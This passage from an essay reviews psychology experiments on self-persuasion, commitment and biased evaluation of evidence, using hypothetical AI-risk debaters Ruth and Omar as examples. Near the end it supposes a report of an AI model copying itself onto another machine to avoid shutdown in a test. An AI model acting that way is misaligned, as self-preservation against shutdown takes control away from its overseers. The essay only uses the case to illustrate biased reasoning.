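Free choice made no difference (d = −0.03), but writing for higher fees did. Students who were asked to do so but were free to refuse ended up more favorable to higher fees than students who wrote about other issues (d = 0.26 for attitudes afterwards and 0.31 for the change since the first survey). Vaidis and colleagues kept students in this analysis even if they had refused to write or had argued for the wrong side. Many earlier researchers had dropped such people, which would have inflated the effect, because they probably hold the strongest views and are the least likely to change them.

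The students who wrote about other issues also became more favorable, by about half a point, so writing the arguments accounts for only about half of the one-point rise. Those students had also read that a committee was considering higher fees, and scores that start so close to the bottom of a scale have little room to fall. The students who argued for higher fees still strongly opposed them afterward, and nobody measured how long the extra half point lasted.

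Students who wrote for higher fees reported more inner conflict, about 2.6 on a five-point scale against 1.9 in the comparison group. But those who felt more conflicted were less favorable to higher fees afterwards, the opposite of what we would expect if conflict had driven the change. Taking conflict into account also didn't shrink the effect of the essay. This doesn't rule out dissonance, since the students who most hated the idea would have felt the most conflict and also been the hardest to move. Vaidis and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have persuaded themselves by thinking of reasons, which doesn't require discomfort.

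Three other psychologists, Pauer, Linne and Erb, reanalyzed the same data in *From the illusion of choice to actual control* (2024). They used students' own reports of how free they had felt, rather than comparing the groups the experimenters had created. Among students who wrote against their own view, only those who reported a lot of freedom shifted toward what they had written. Pauer and colleagues take this as support for the original theory.

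Nobody randomized how free students felt. In their reply, *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) point out that a student with a strong view may both feel less free while writing against it and be less likely to change it. People who feel in control of their lives may also find it easier to change their minds. Among students who wrote about other issues, those who felt freer became less favorable to higher fees, which dissonance theory doesn't obviously explain. The reanalysis was also exploratory, meaning that nobody had registered a plan for it before seeing the data.

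A stronger objection is that an experiment with real compulsion might have found a difference, because many of the students who received an instruction didn't feel forced. On average, they rated their freedom to decline at 4.4 out of 9. Sleegers and colleagues reply that nine earlier experiments reported even higher ratings in their low-choice groups and were still interpreted as support for the theory. They also reviewed 104 earlier experiments of this kind. The median group size was 13.5, whereas detecting an average-sized effect reliably takes about 86 people per group, and none of the experiments was preregistered.

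So the large effects in the older literature are poor evidence about what an assigned essay does, and a shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation is a better guess. Having the debating club choose his side also appears to give someone like Omar little protection, since the students who could say "I was told to" moved as far as those who couldn't.

### Debaters with randomly assigned sides

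Competitive debating is closer to a month of arguing about AI than a five-minute essay on tuition fees is, because debaters argue often, care about winning and take on serious political questions. Tournament organizers also assign them to sides at random, which gives researchers a natural experiment. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) covered 473 debaters from 58 countries and 19 debate topics at four international tournaments.

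Debaters learned the topic and their side, prepared for 15 minutes without research, and then debated for an hour. They answered questions at the start of the tournament, after preparing, and after the debate but before hearing who had won. They estimated the probability that a factual statement favoring one side was true. In a debate about whether to regret the EU's freedom of movement, for example, the statement was that more than 35% of UK citizens in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in Europe's border-free zone. Debaters also estimated how likely the side in favor was to win most of the parallel debates on the same topic, excluding their own, so a high answer reflected confidence in the case rather than in their own skill. They also divided money between a neutral charity and one whose cause favored one side.

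Future opponents held the same factual beliefs at the start of the tournament. Fifteen minutes of preparation moved the two sides' beliefs about 7 percentage points apart. Their estimates of which side would win the parallel debates differed by about 6 points. Both gaps are roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Preparation had no clear effect on donations at that stage. Averaged over all three measures, the effect was about a fifth as large as in comparable laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that laboratory researchers may have picked issues on which people change their views easily, and that journals may have favored large effects.

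These figures compare opposing sides, so a typical debater moved less than the whole gap. At the two online tournaments, the judges, who had no side to defend, answered the same factual questions and averaged 54.6% on a scale where higher numbers favor the side proposing the motion. Debaters on that side averaged 60.5%, and their opponents averaged 51.5%.

The debaters seem to have answered sincerely. Accurate answers gave them a better chance of a cash prize, and raising the prize from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, but that difference could easily be chance. The debaters also had no good reason to take their assignment as a hint about which side was right, since they all knew it was random.

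Debaters with more than the median years of debating experience had a smaller gap in factual beliefs, about 4 points compared with 10 among the rest, but they were just as overconfident about their side's chances. Expert judges predicted the effect quite well, so the debating community evidently knows about it, but the debaters still showed it.

Biased scanning explains part of the shift. While preparing, debaters came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounted for 44% of the effect on confidence but only 14% of the effect on factual beliefs. Most of the change in factual beliefs must have come from something else, such as the quality of the arguments debaters found or how they judged them.

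### An hour of hearing the other side

The debate itself comes closer to testing hardening, because every debater spent an hour listening to the best arguments the other side could find. If they had weighed those arguments fairly, it seems the two sides should have moved closer together. But the gap in factual beliefs only shrank from about 7 points to 5, and the gap in confidence, which the researchers measured after the debate only at the online tournaments, grew from about 7 to 8. Neither change was statistically significant. The debaters had been listening, since they could list 3.5 arguments for the other side on average after the debate, up from 2.8 before it.

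Two debaters who start apart and see the same evidence don't have to converge, even if both follow Bayes' rule exactly, so a remaining gap doesn't show that taking a side made them less responsive. Suppose one debater starts at 51.5% and her opponent at 60.5%, and the debate gives both of them evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. They end at about 68% and 75%. Most of the gap remains, even though both have doubled their odds and neither has hardened.

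If the two sides' beliefs differ only because each side had thought of different arguments, they should converge after the debate, which exposed everyone to all of those arguments. But the imbalance in the arguments each side listed explained little of the gap in factual beliefs. The debaters also kept rehearsing their own case during that hour, which could have offset any pull toward the other side's.

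Another comparison hints that rehearsal did hinder agreement. Debaters' factual beliefs also differed according to their politics, by about 4.6 points before the debate but only 1.4 points afterwards. Many debaters were arguing against their own politics, so the debate gave them no consistent reason to defend their political views, and Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that disagreement lasts only when people keep trying to persuade. This is plausible, but both figures have wide margins of error and the drop could be chance. The study also had no group that heard the same debate without having a side. The judges would have been ideal, but the researchers did not ask them about their factual beliefs again after the debate.

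At the end of the online tournaments, on the second day, debaters again answered the factual questions from the first survey. The effect was still 80% as large as it had been right after the debates, even though they had since argued about at least one unrelated topic. Remembering their original answers might have pulled them back toward those answers, which makes the result more impressive. No one tracked them after that.

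The effect also varied a lot by topic. On whether to hire private military companies against terrorism, the gap in factual beliefs was more than three times the average, but debaters' confidence shifted slightly in the opposite direction from the one expected. None of the published topics was about AI risk, and with this much variation the average is only a rough guide to how far arguing an assigned side would shift Ruth's or Omar's views.

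### How a role changes the way people judge arguments

A much older experiment recorded how people judged arguments, which is closer to the question of hardening than the beliefs recorded in the experiments above. In *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, Greenwald (1969) asked 50 students at Ohio State University whether college education should be general or specialized. He then arbitrarily assigned each student one of the two positions and told them to prepare to write in favor of it, so some expected to defend their own view and others to argue against it.

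Before the students could write anything, Greenwald gave them ten one-sentence arguments, five for each kind of education. One was that a student who takes a variety of courses can better decide which field suits her. He asked the students to judge each argument as valid or invalid on its merits, whichever side it supported. They then gave their opinions again, and the experiment ended without anyone writing an essay.

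Greenwald scored a judgment +1 if the student accepted an argument for specialized education or rejected one against it, and −1 if the judgment favored general education. Totals could range from −10 to +10. A student who accepted all ten arguments would score 0, and a score of +4 means that seven judgments favored specialized education and three favored general. Greenwald later put 48 more students through the same steps without mentioning an essay.

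| What students expected to do | Average score, students who preferred general education | Average score, students who preferred specialized education | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend their own view | −3.87 | 4.08 | 7.95 |
| No essay | −3.44 | 2.00 | 5.44 |
| Argue for the other side | 0.00 | 1.70 | 1.70 |

Students who expected to defend their own view in an essay accepted arguments for it and rejected arguments against it. Students who expected to argue for the other side judged the two sets about equally, and those on opposite sides of the issue no longer differed reliably in their judgments. Students who expected no essay fell in between. Preparing to argue against their own side seems to have removed most of the students' usual bias toward it.

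The evidence that defending one's own view made the bias worse is weaker. Compared with students who expected no essay, the drop from 5.44 to 1.70 had a p-value of .03, and the rise from 5.44 to 7.95 had a p-value of .09. Both p-values come from one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. The more usual two-tailed tests would roughly double them. Greenwald says the increase in bias isn't conclusive. He also tested the students without an essay only after the main experiment, so random assignment doesn't guarantee that they were comparable to the rest.

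Greenwald concludes that preparing to argue against their own view makes people open-minded. His numbers also fit another explanation, that these students had two biases that happened to cancel out. Being assigned a side shifted students' judgments toward it by about three points, whichever view they started with. That shift added to the existing bias of students defending their own view, but it offset the bias of students arguing against theirs, leaving them near zero and making them look impartial.

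An earlier version of the experiment, with 66 students, gives some support to this account. Students who expected to argue against their own view leaned slightly toward the assigned side, scoring 1.58 and −1.81 on a scale from −12 to +12, whereas an impartial judge wouldn't lean either way. But the lean wasn't statistically reliable, and the instructions may have encouraged it by asking students to consider whether each argument would be useful for their essay.

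The effect of a stronger role depends on which account is right. If the role makes people impartial, a month in it should leave Omar better at judging AI news in general. If it only adds a second bias, enough time in it could make him too ready to accept bad news and too quick to explain away good news.

Opinions shifted as well, although the students hadn't presented any arguments. On a scale from 0 to 20, where higher scores favor specialized education, students who expected to argue for it averaged 12.0 and those who expected to argue against it averaged 9.4. They may have been composing the essay in their heads, or judging the one-sentence arguments differently may have changed their opinions. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but it does show that part of what looks like self-persuasion can begin as soon as a person accepts a role. This fits the gap that appeared among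 the debaters before anyone spoke.

### Which roles could harden people

Role-play is more likely to cause hardening when people argue for a view they already hold. Omar's original task, to argue for a month that AI will stay a tool, is an example. Greenwald's results suggest that if he read the report of a self-copying model while preparing his next speech, he would be more inclined than usual to call it irrelevant. Ruth's task is harder to classify. She argues that catastrophe is probable, which is a stronger claim than she believes, but she is already more worried than most people, so she is mostly arguing in the direction she already leans.

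If two people who disagree swapped sides, each would probably judge unwelcome evidence more fairly, at least while preparing, but their own positions would also shift. In Greenwald's experiment, students who preferred general education but expected to argue for specialized education scored 10.2 on the final opinion scale, compared with 7.6 for students with the same preference and no essay to write. A researcher who argues the other side to keep an open mind should therefore expect to believe it slightly more afterward, even if the exercise taught her nothing new.

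Greenwald also suspected that the benefit applies only to information people haven't met before. Someone who has already learned to reject an argument may go on rejecting it whichever side she is assigned. If so, the exercise would do little to help people reconsider old arguments about whether machines can have goals, but it could still help them judge a new test result fairly.

None of the researchers gave people new evidence after the role ended. Greenwald's students judged arguments before writing their essays, and the debaters heard the other side while they were still trying to win. The students who wrote about tuition fees received no contrary evidence. But Ruth and Omar will meet most of the evidence that matters after they have stopped arguing. The role may stop affecting how they judge evidence once it ends, while the shift in their beliefs lasts at least until the next day. In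 that case, a debater would start with slightly different beliefs but respond normally to new evidence. To test this, researchers would need an experiment that introduces new evidence only after the debate ends.

Unlike someone who has publicly stated a view as her own, an assigned debater can also change her mind without embarrassment, since everyone knows she didn't choose her side.

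## Stating a view, repeating it and defending it

When Ruth posts on her own website that she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, she has chosen the number herself. If she changes it later, she and her readers will notice. A commitment effect is a drop in how much people use new information after they have stated or chosen a view. Researchers who study it usually give people new information after they say what they think, a stage that most experiments on explaining and arguing leave out.

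### Writing down an estimate

Falk and Zimmermann (2018) attribute the harm done by a written first estimate to an internal desire to act consistently. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Preferences for Consistency* (2011), they seated 54 people around a table with a bowl of peas and asked them to guess how many it held. The answer was 3,000, and a good guess earned up to €10. Twenty-eight people wrote down an estimate, raised a hand and waited for the experimenter to record it. The other 26 looked at the bowl for about as long but wrote nothing. Everyone then unexpectedly received a sheet explaining that average guesses are often close to the truth and that an earlier group had averaged 2,615. The first group could now revise their estimates, and the second group gave theirs.

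The hint was worth taking, since only 5 of the 28 first estimates were closer to the true count of 3,000 than the hint of 2,615 was. But only about 28% of the people who had already written an estimate finished within 300 of the hint, compared with 54% of those who hadn't. On average, the first group's final answers were 464 peas further from the hint and 512 further from the true count than the second group's. People who revised their estimates moved toward the hint, but many stayed at or near their first number.

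With so few participants, the effect size is uncertain, and one of the two tests of the 464-pea difference missed the usual threshold for significance. The design also allows more mundane explanations. Participants who had written an estimate could leave it unchanged, while the others had to write one just after reading "2,615". And a person who only looks at a bowl may never settle on a number. Falk and Zimmermann assume that both groups formed a belief, but if those who only looked mostly didn't, the others may have revised less because they had an opinion at all, whether or not they had stated it.

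Their own explanation is that consistency makes people look strong and knowledgeable. Suppose some people know the right answer and never waver, while the rest are guessing. Changing an answer then marks a person as a guesser. In their model, a guesser whose new information contradicts her first answer will repeat that answer anyway if

α × β ≥ 1 − 2l

where α is the share of people who really know, β is how much she cares about passing for one of them, and l is the probability she now gives to her first answer. If half of people know and β is 0.8, the left side is 0.4. She therefore repeats her first answer as long as she still gives it at least a 30% chance of being right. At 20%, she switches.

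In this model, her belief follows Bayes' rule exactly and only her answer stays the same. If Ruth behaved like this, an interviewer would record a sensitivity well below 1 even though the evidence had moved her belief as far as it should. This problem is different from hardening and would be easier to fix, for instance with anonymous forecasts. But Falk and Zimmermann point out that the audience can also be the person herself. People remember what they did better than what they knew at the time, so they may judge their own strength of mind by whether their answers match. The "internal desire" in the 2018 article fits this version better, and anonymity wouldn't reduce it much.

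Another of the 2011 experiments shows how strong the outside pressure can be. People estimated how often the letter "e" appeared in two texts, knowing that the number was the same in both. In one group, people competed in pairs for a €10 prize, and a judge chose each winner after seeing only how far apart each person's two estimates were. Three quarters of the judges picked the more consistent person. The competitors evidently expected this, because their two estimates differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 in a group without judges. The more consistent people were also more accurate in the group without judges, but not among the competitors. If the public rewards AI experts for never changing their estimates, consistency could likewise stop being a sign of accuracy among those experts.

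Even a statement about an imaginary situation can affect what people do later. Falk and Zimmermann gave 64 people a questionnaire, and half of the copies asked how much of €15 the person would give to charity in an experiment. The average answer was €4.27. Everyone then received a real €15. Those who had answered the hypothetical question gave €5.38 on average, and two thirds of them gave exactly the sum they had named. Those who had not been asked gave €7.63 on average. People named much less than they would otherwise have given, and naming a sum lowered their real donations.

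The same researchers also asked 95 students whether a brutal murderer should stay in prison for life. Ninety-two percent of those asked only this question agreed, compared with 68% of those first asked whether everyone, including dangerous criminals, deserves a second chance. Falk and Zimmermann see a wish for consistency here too, but the first question may simply have reminded people of a reason for mercy. And of the 47 students who answered both questions, 26 endorsed second chances and 32 endorsed life in prison, so at least 11 endorsed both. Their wish for consistency can't have been very strong.

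### A choice halfway through the evidence

Commitment effects also occur in tasks where nobody's reputation is at stake. Bronfman et al. (2015), in *Decisions reduce sensitivity to subsequent information*, showed 21 people eight numbers in quick succession. On some trials people then had to say whether the average so far was above or below 50, and on others they pressed the space bar. Eight more numbers followed, and people estimated the average of all sixteen. The second eight numbers influenced the estimate less when people had made a choice halfway through.

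This design avoids the main problems with the pea experiment. The same people did both kinds of trial and learned which kind they were doing only after the first eight numbers, so they must have processed those numbers the same way in both. They also had to give a final estimate on both kinds of trial, and had no earlier estimate they could leave unchanged.

The experiment also separates hardening from position shift. A choice might push the running estimate toward the chosen side by a fixed amount, which is a position shift, or it might reduce the weight of later numbers, which is hardening. If the second eight numbers average either 40 or 60 and count for half of the final estimate, the two cases lead to answers 10 points apart. A fixed push toward the low side lowers both answers but leaves them 10 points apart. If the weight of the later numbers falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the answers are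 only 8 points apart. The lower weight explained the data better than the fixed push. This is probably the best direct demonstration that committing to a view can make a person less responsive to later evidence, although the view concerned a string of numbers.

People can become less responsive to new evidence without becoming less accurate. Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2021), in *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, reanalyzed the number experiment together with one in which ten people judged the direction of moving dots. When people hadn't made a choice, they gave later evidence too much weight relative to earlier evidence, and after a choice they gave it too little. The total weight hardly changed, and neither did the relationship between the final estimates and the true averages. Bronfman et al. had reported that choices made the number estimates worse, so whether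 choices reduce accuracy isn't settled, but at least part of the effect was to replace one mistake with another. People who follow AI news may also tend to overreact to the latest release, and having written down what they concluded last year could help counter that.

A bias against unwelcome evidence is harder to defend. In the dot experiment, people saw a cloud of dots, said whether it was moving clockwise or counterclockwise of a line, saw a second cloud and then estimated the average direction of the two. *Confirmation bias through selective overweighting of choice-consistent evidence* (Talluri, Urai and colleagues, 2018) reports that the second cloud counted for more than the first if it agreed with the person's choice and for less if it disagreed. The number experiment showed a similar bias. Because people judged the first cloud correctly only about 81% of the time, the researchers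 could tell that the bias followed the person's choice rather than the dots' actual direction.

Suppose Ruth develops a bias of this kind after posting her estimate, so that her sensitivity is 1.2 for bad news about AI and 0.6 for good news. She then reads one report with a likelihood ratio of 3 and another with a ratio of one third. The two should cancel out and leave her at 20%, but her odds rise by a factor of 3^0.6, or about 1.9, and she ends at 33%. A critic who tested her only with bad news would find her unusually open to evidence.

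Brain recordings suggest that people take in evidence against their view but make less use of it. Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, had 30 people watch twelve discs appear one at a time around a screen and estimate the center of the distribution they came from. After six discs, people either judged whether the center lay to the left or right, or received a hint that was correct 75% of the time. The discs that came just after a choice influenced the estimate more if they agreed with that choice. Hints had a similar but weaker effect. Magnetic recordings showed that the brain had registered the contradicting discs precisely, but that people made less use of them. Park and colleagues conclude that this leaves room for deliberate control, since people might learn to use information they have already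 taken in, but they didn't test whether people can do this.

One reason this might happen, described in *Post-decision biases*, is that people keep later estimates consistent with an earlier judgment by treating that judgment as settled.

*Post-decision biases reveal a self-consistency principle in perceptual inference* proposes that someone who has judged the dots clockwise then makes estimates as if counterclockwise were no longer possible. When Talluri and colleagues extended this idea to evidence that arrives after the choice, it reproduced the bias against dots that contradicted the choice but predicted people's overall estimates poorly.

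Outside the laboratory, people also choose which evidence to see. Participants in *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* spent more of their viewing time on the option they had already chosen, especially when they were confident, and this made them more likely to stick with a wrong choice. The effect disappeared when the experimenter decided what they saw. That is hard to reconcile with the dot and disc experiments, where a bias appeared even though experimenters controlled all the evidence, but the tasks were different. If Ruth's post changes which newsletters she reads, that could matter more than any change in how she weighs a given report, although choosing what to look at isn't strictly hardening.

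### Who knows what you said

The experimenter saw the pea estimates, so that experiment can't show whether a private note would have had the same effect. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard had already compared the two in 1955, with a task in which people judged the length of lines after learning of other people's wrong answers. Some first wrote their own judgment on a sheet they would sign and hand in, and others on a sheet they would throw away. Both groups went along with the wrong answers much less often than people who had written nothing, and the private sheet reduced conformity nearly as much as the signed one.

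So an audience doesn't seem to be necessary, which fits the internal desire for consistency that Falk and Zimmermann describe. In this case, the commitment also made people more accurate, because the researchers had arranged for the other answers to be wrong. In the pea experiment, by contrast, the first guess was poor and the hint was good. Neither result is much evidence of whether committing to a view helps or harms on average. That depends on whether the first judgment or the later information deserves more trust, and people disagree about that in the case of AI.

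However, expecting an audience can change how people think, and the effect depends on whether they have already taken a position. Philip Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger (1989) studied people who expected to justify their political views to someone else. Those who hadn't yet taken a position tended to move toward the other person's views if they knew them. If they didn't, they reasoned more flexibly and considered more sides of the issue. Those who had already taken a position put most of their effort into justifying it.

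Suppose a parliamentary committee invites Omar to explain his estimate of AI risk. If he hasn't published one and can't guess what the members think, the invitation will probably make him look harder for what he has missed. If he published an estimate of 0.12% last year, he is more likely to collect reasons to support it. Tetlock and his colleagues measured people's thoughts and stated attitudes, not their response to a new finding, so they found a state of mind in which hardening is likely but did not test whether it happens.

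### Giving the same answer many times

Well-known people in AI have to state their view of the risk repeatedly, often with little news since the last time. Yearsley and Pothos (2016), in *Intermediate Judgments Inhibit Belief Updating*, tested something similar with a murder case. They recruited 450 people online to read about a Mr. Smith, whose roommate had died of an overdose of sleeping pills. The prosecution claimed that Smith had put the pills in the man's drink, and the defense claimed suicide. Participants gave a verdict and a reason for it. About 95% thought Smith innocent, and the researchers analyzed only their responses.

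Participants then read twelve pieces of evidence from the prosecution, such as Smith's earlier conviction for assault. Each was weak, but together they made a fairly strong case. One group gave a second verdict only at the end. Five other groups also gave verdicts along the way, after every one, two, three, four or six pieces, and had to justify each verdict.

Being asked for an opinion gave people no new information about Smith, but those who gave more verdicts along the way were generally more likely to say "innocent" every time, including the last. If the requests had no effect, these people should have been less likely to do so, because each extra verdict was another chance to say "guilty", if only by mistake. The pattern weakened when the verdicts came very often, which Yearsley and Pothos attributed to such mistakes. They ran the experiment twice and reached the same conclusions.

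They had predicted the result from a model that borrows its mathematics from quantum theory. In the simplest version, the chance that someone says "innocent" at all of N evenly spaced verdicts is

cos²ᴺ(γ ÷ N)

where γ is an angle that represents the total pull of the evidence. If γ is 60 degrees, a person who gives one verdict at the end has a 25% chance of still saying "innocent". With a second verdict at the halfway point, the chance of saying it both times is 56%. With four verdicts it is 76%, and with twelve it is 91%. The reason is that each verdict resets the person's half-formed doubts, so the evidence has to start again from the beginning. The data favored a fuller version of this model over a matched Bayesian one by a factor of about 340,000. That is strong evidence against the idea that asking has no effect, but ordinary psychology could produce a reset too. A person may look at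 each new item, decide that it isn't enough to convict, and forget how much the earlier items had already worried her.

Ruth could make this mistake with AI news. Twelve reports with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 each would, if independent, multiply her odds by 23 and take her from 20% to 85%. Any one of them alone would take her only to about 25%. If an interviewer asks after each report whether it has changed her mind, she can sincerely answer "not really" every time. But if she goes back to 20% after each answer, she will have ignored strong evidence even though she dismissed none of the reports.

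The murder case doesn't separate repetition from justification, though, since people had to give a reason with every verdict. It also doesn't fully separate hardening from a shift in position. Perhaps each defense of Smith made him seem more innocent, and the next piece of evidence then had its full effect on a weaker belief in his guilt. We can't distinguish these explanations because the verdicts were yes-or-no and all the evidence pointed the same way.

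Repetition may also keep people from noticing changes. Russell Fazio, Janet Ledbetter and Tamara Towles-Schwen (2000) had some people report several times how they felt about a set of photographs, while others did a task that didn't involve their attitudes. Later everyone saw some of the same photographs and some altered versions. The people who had rehearsed their attitudes were worse at detecting the alterations. A well-practiced attitude comes to mind as soon as its object appears, which usually saves effort but seems to make changes in the object harder to notice.

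Fazio and his colleagues studied small visual changes, so their findings may not extend to opinions about technology. If they do, people who have said the same things about AI for years might fail to notice when it changes. If Omar has remarked a hundred times that language models only imitate text, he may look at a new system and see another imitator. He would be missing the evidence that the system is different rather than rejecting it. In the disc experiment, by contrast, people's brains registered the contrary evidence, but it then had too little influence. Omar would need help looking carefully at what is new if he had missed the evidence, but help weighing it more fairly if he had already seen it.

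### Surviving an attack

Defending a view against an opponent exposes it to objections, and William McGuire's research on inoculation, which he began around 1960, suggests that this often strengthens the view. McGuire studied beliefs that people had rarely heard questioned, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. Some people read a few weak attacks on the belief along with replies to them, while others read only arguments in its favor. The first group was better at resisting a stronger attack later, even when it used arguments they hadn't seen before.

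This comes close to hardening, because people responded less to a later challenge after a preparation that included arguing. But the replies gave them information, and someone who has learned why an objection fails is right to be less persuaded by it. The resistance to new arguments is worrying because the replies hadn't addressed them. If Ruth's friends all worry about AI, she will probably first hear the skeptics' case from people who disagree with it, in a weak form and with a rebuttal. When she later meets a skeptic like Omar, she may feel that she has already heard his arguments.

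Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty (2002) found that people who argued successfully against a message often became more certain of their original attitude, even though the attitude itself was no more extreme. This happened only when they believed the message was strong. The added certainty also helped them resist a further attack.

It is as if winning an argument had moved a person's belief from a Beta(2, 8) distribution toward Beta(20, 80).

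Some of that certainty may be justified. If a view survives a serious attempt to refute it, that should count in its favor, and the harder the test, the more it should count. But Ruth may find it easy to produce a convincing answer to an objection whether or not she is right. She would learn more if a listener with no stake in the answer agreed that it was convincing.

### "Cached Selves"

In their 2009 essay "Cached Selves", Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk applied this kind of research to a community in which many people were thinking about advanced AI. They warned that people build a picture of themselves from what they remember saying and doing, and then live up to it, so a remark made to please friends can become a belief. One of their examples is a person who spends a lot of time with singularitarians, people who expect smarter-than-human AI to transform the world, and who decides to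 slightly distrust her own leanings toward that view.

The evidence supports a weaker form of their basic claim. Saying something tends to shift a person toward it, and the number and dot experiments support the further claim that it can make the person less open to later information. But they also thought that a statement has this effect mainly when a person makes it without obvious outside pressure, and the 39 laboratories that studied essays on tuition fees found no sign of this.

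Salamon and Rayhawk also say that the effects last for the medium to long term. Their most striking evidence is a pair of experiments in which Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked homeowners to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front yard. Only 19% of those asked directly agreed, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a tiny sign two weeks before. But the experiments measured agreement to a second request rather than belief, and homeowners received no evidence between the requests that they could have ignored. In experiments on explaining and arguing, the longest effects on opinions lasted about a week.

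Salamon and Rayhawk offer several possibilities to consider, including staying anonymous, avoiding claims that would be embarrassing to take back, and telling people in advance that one often changes one's mind. They don't claim to have tested these. The suggestions make sense if people stay consistent to impress others, because each one makes a change of mind less damaging to a person's reputation. In Falk and Zimmermann's model, they lower β. They should help less if the pressure comes from inside, as it seemed to with Deutsch and Gerard's discarded sheets, and they would not help if making a choice directly reduces the weight a person gives to later evidence.

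### How much carries over to AI

In the dot experiment, the second cloud appeared two seconds after the first. The pea guessers got their hint within minutes, and the whole murder case took about ten minutes. In the disc experiment, the bias was clearest in the discs shown right after the choice. Ruth will get most of her evidence months or years after she states her view. By then, a momentary loss of attention to contrary evidence would have long passed, but a reputation for holding the view might remain and could well have grown.

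The stakes were also small. Nobody's job or friendships depended on the number of peas, and the participants in the murder case received 50 cents. Real commitments might therefore harden people far more. But low stakes also give people little reason to be careful, and an official deciding whether to restrict a new model has more reason to get the answer right than a student estimating the number of peas in a bowl.

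All of the estimation tasks also had correct answers. The researchers knew how much weight the later evidence deserved, and people in the pea experiment who ignored the hint earned less that same day. With AI, a person who wants to keep her view can nearly always argue that a finding is weak evidence, and she may be right. She also won't lose any pay if her prediction about 2100 is wrong.

Revising a stated view about AI might in one respect be easier than revising an estimate of the peas in a bowl. The number of peas never changed, so giving a new answer amounted to admitting that the old one was wrong. Falk and Zimmermann expect the pressure to stay consistent to reverse when circumstances have clearly changed, because repeating an old answer then looks rigid or even stupid. They add that people who change their minds will make sure others know about the change in circumstances. AI systems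 change every few months, so if a new model copies itself onto another machine, Omar can raise his estimate and truthfully say that no model had done so when he gave the old one.

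## What happens when contrary evidence arrives

Omar, who has spent a month arguing that AI will stay a tool, reads that a model has copied itself onto another machine and avoided shutdown. He reads the methods twice, notices the second time that the testers had told the model to keep running at all costs, and decides that it was only following instructions. If the testers had reported that the model accepted shutdown, he would probably have read only the summary. His objection may well be right, but he looks for flaws only in findings he dislikes, so he misses the flaws in the others.

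### Looking harder at unwelcome arguments

Disconfirmation bias is the tendency to work harder at refuting arguments against one's beliefs than arguments for them. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, asked 54 University of Michigan students to judge 14 short arguments on seven issues. One argument was that the death penalty could kill innocent people, so the state should abolish it. The researchers had measured the students' beliefs four to six weeks earlier. They told the students to judge only how well each conclusion followed from its premise, whether or not they agreed with the conclusion.

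On five of the seven issues, students rated arguments against their own view about half as strong as arguments for it. They also spent longer reading the opposing arguments, and the thoughts they listed afterwards were mostly objections to those arguments. The bias didn't appear for random alcohol checks on drivers or death sentences for murderers under 16, the two issues students said they knew least about.

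In a second experiment, 85 Brown University students with clear views on the death penalty and similar knowledge of it read a single argument against it. Supporters of the death penalty listed 5.2 thoughts on average, compared with 3.5 for opponents. Supporters with strong feelings rated the argument lower and wrote more objections than supporters with equally extreme but calmer views, though they often repeated themselves. Edwards and Smith suspected that people take a long list of objections as a sign that an argument is weak, even when several of the objections repeat the same point. For example, Omar might write that the test was artificial, that no company would run a model this way and that a laboratory isn't the real world, but these are all roughly the same objection.

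Edwards and Smith also argue that some of this behavior is sensible. Checking an argument takes effort, which is most worthwhile when the conclusion seems improbable and a mistake is therefore likely. A scientist whose result contradicts a well-established principle will first look for a fault in the procedure. But this extra scrutiny is justified only if the person had good reasons for the original belief, and it doesn't justify counting the same objection three times.

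Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper asked in 1979 whether one-sided criticism drives people further apart. Guess and Coppock (2020) reproduce the 1979 results in full in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash*. Lord and his colleagues picked 24 firm supporters of the death penalty and 24 firm opponents from a survey of 151 Stanford undergraduates. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. For each study, students first saw a card with the result and then read about the method, some criticisms and the researchers' replies. They rated the studies, and the change in their own views, on scales from −8 to 8.

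| Average rating | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Change in support after seeing only the result: deterrence | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Change in support after seeing only the result: no deterrence | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Change in support after the details and criticisms: deterrence | 0.8 | −0.9 |
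| Change in support after the details and criticisms: no deterrence | 0.7 | −0.8 |

The first two rows show biased assimilation, the tendency to judge evidence as better when it agrees with what one already thinks. In the other rows, both groups of students reported moving toward each study's finding when they had seen only the results. After they read the details and criticisms, supporters reported becoming more favorable to the death penalty and opponents less favorable, whichever study they had just read. For the two studies together, supporters reported a change of 1.5 points and opponents a change of −1.7.

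Lord and his colleagues concluded that mixed evidence can push people with opposing views further apart. The timing suggests that the criticisms mattered, because they gave each student reasons to dismiss the study that contradicted their view. Edwards and Smith point out that ready-made criticisms may also have encouraged students to argue back when they otherwise wouldn't have.

### Reported change and measured change

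The students in 1979 described how their own views had changed, which people may not do accurately. Someone who has just read a study that supports her side may say her view has grown stronger when she has only been reminded of it. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarization on the death penalty when they used reported change. Other researchers have instead asked people for their views before and after the evidence and measured the difference. Guess and Coppock write that no replication using this method has found polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that people sometimes become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but not often.

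The original design also had no comparison group, because every student read both studies. Guess and Coppock therefore randomly assigned 287 supporters and 395 opponents of the death penalty to read different pairs of reports. Some read two reports that found deterrence, some read two that found the opposite, and others read one of each or reports with unclear results. Everyone answered the same questions before and after reading, on a scale from 1 to 7.

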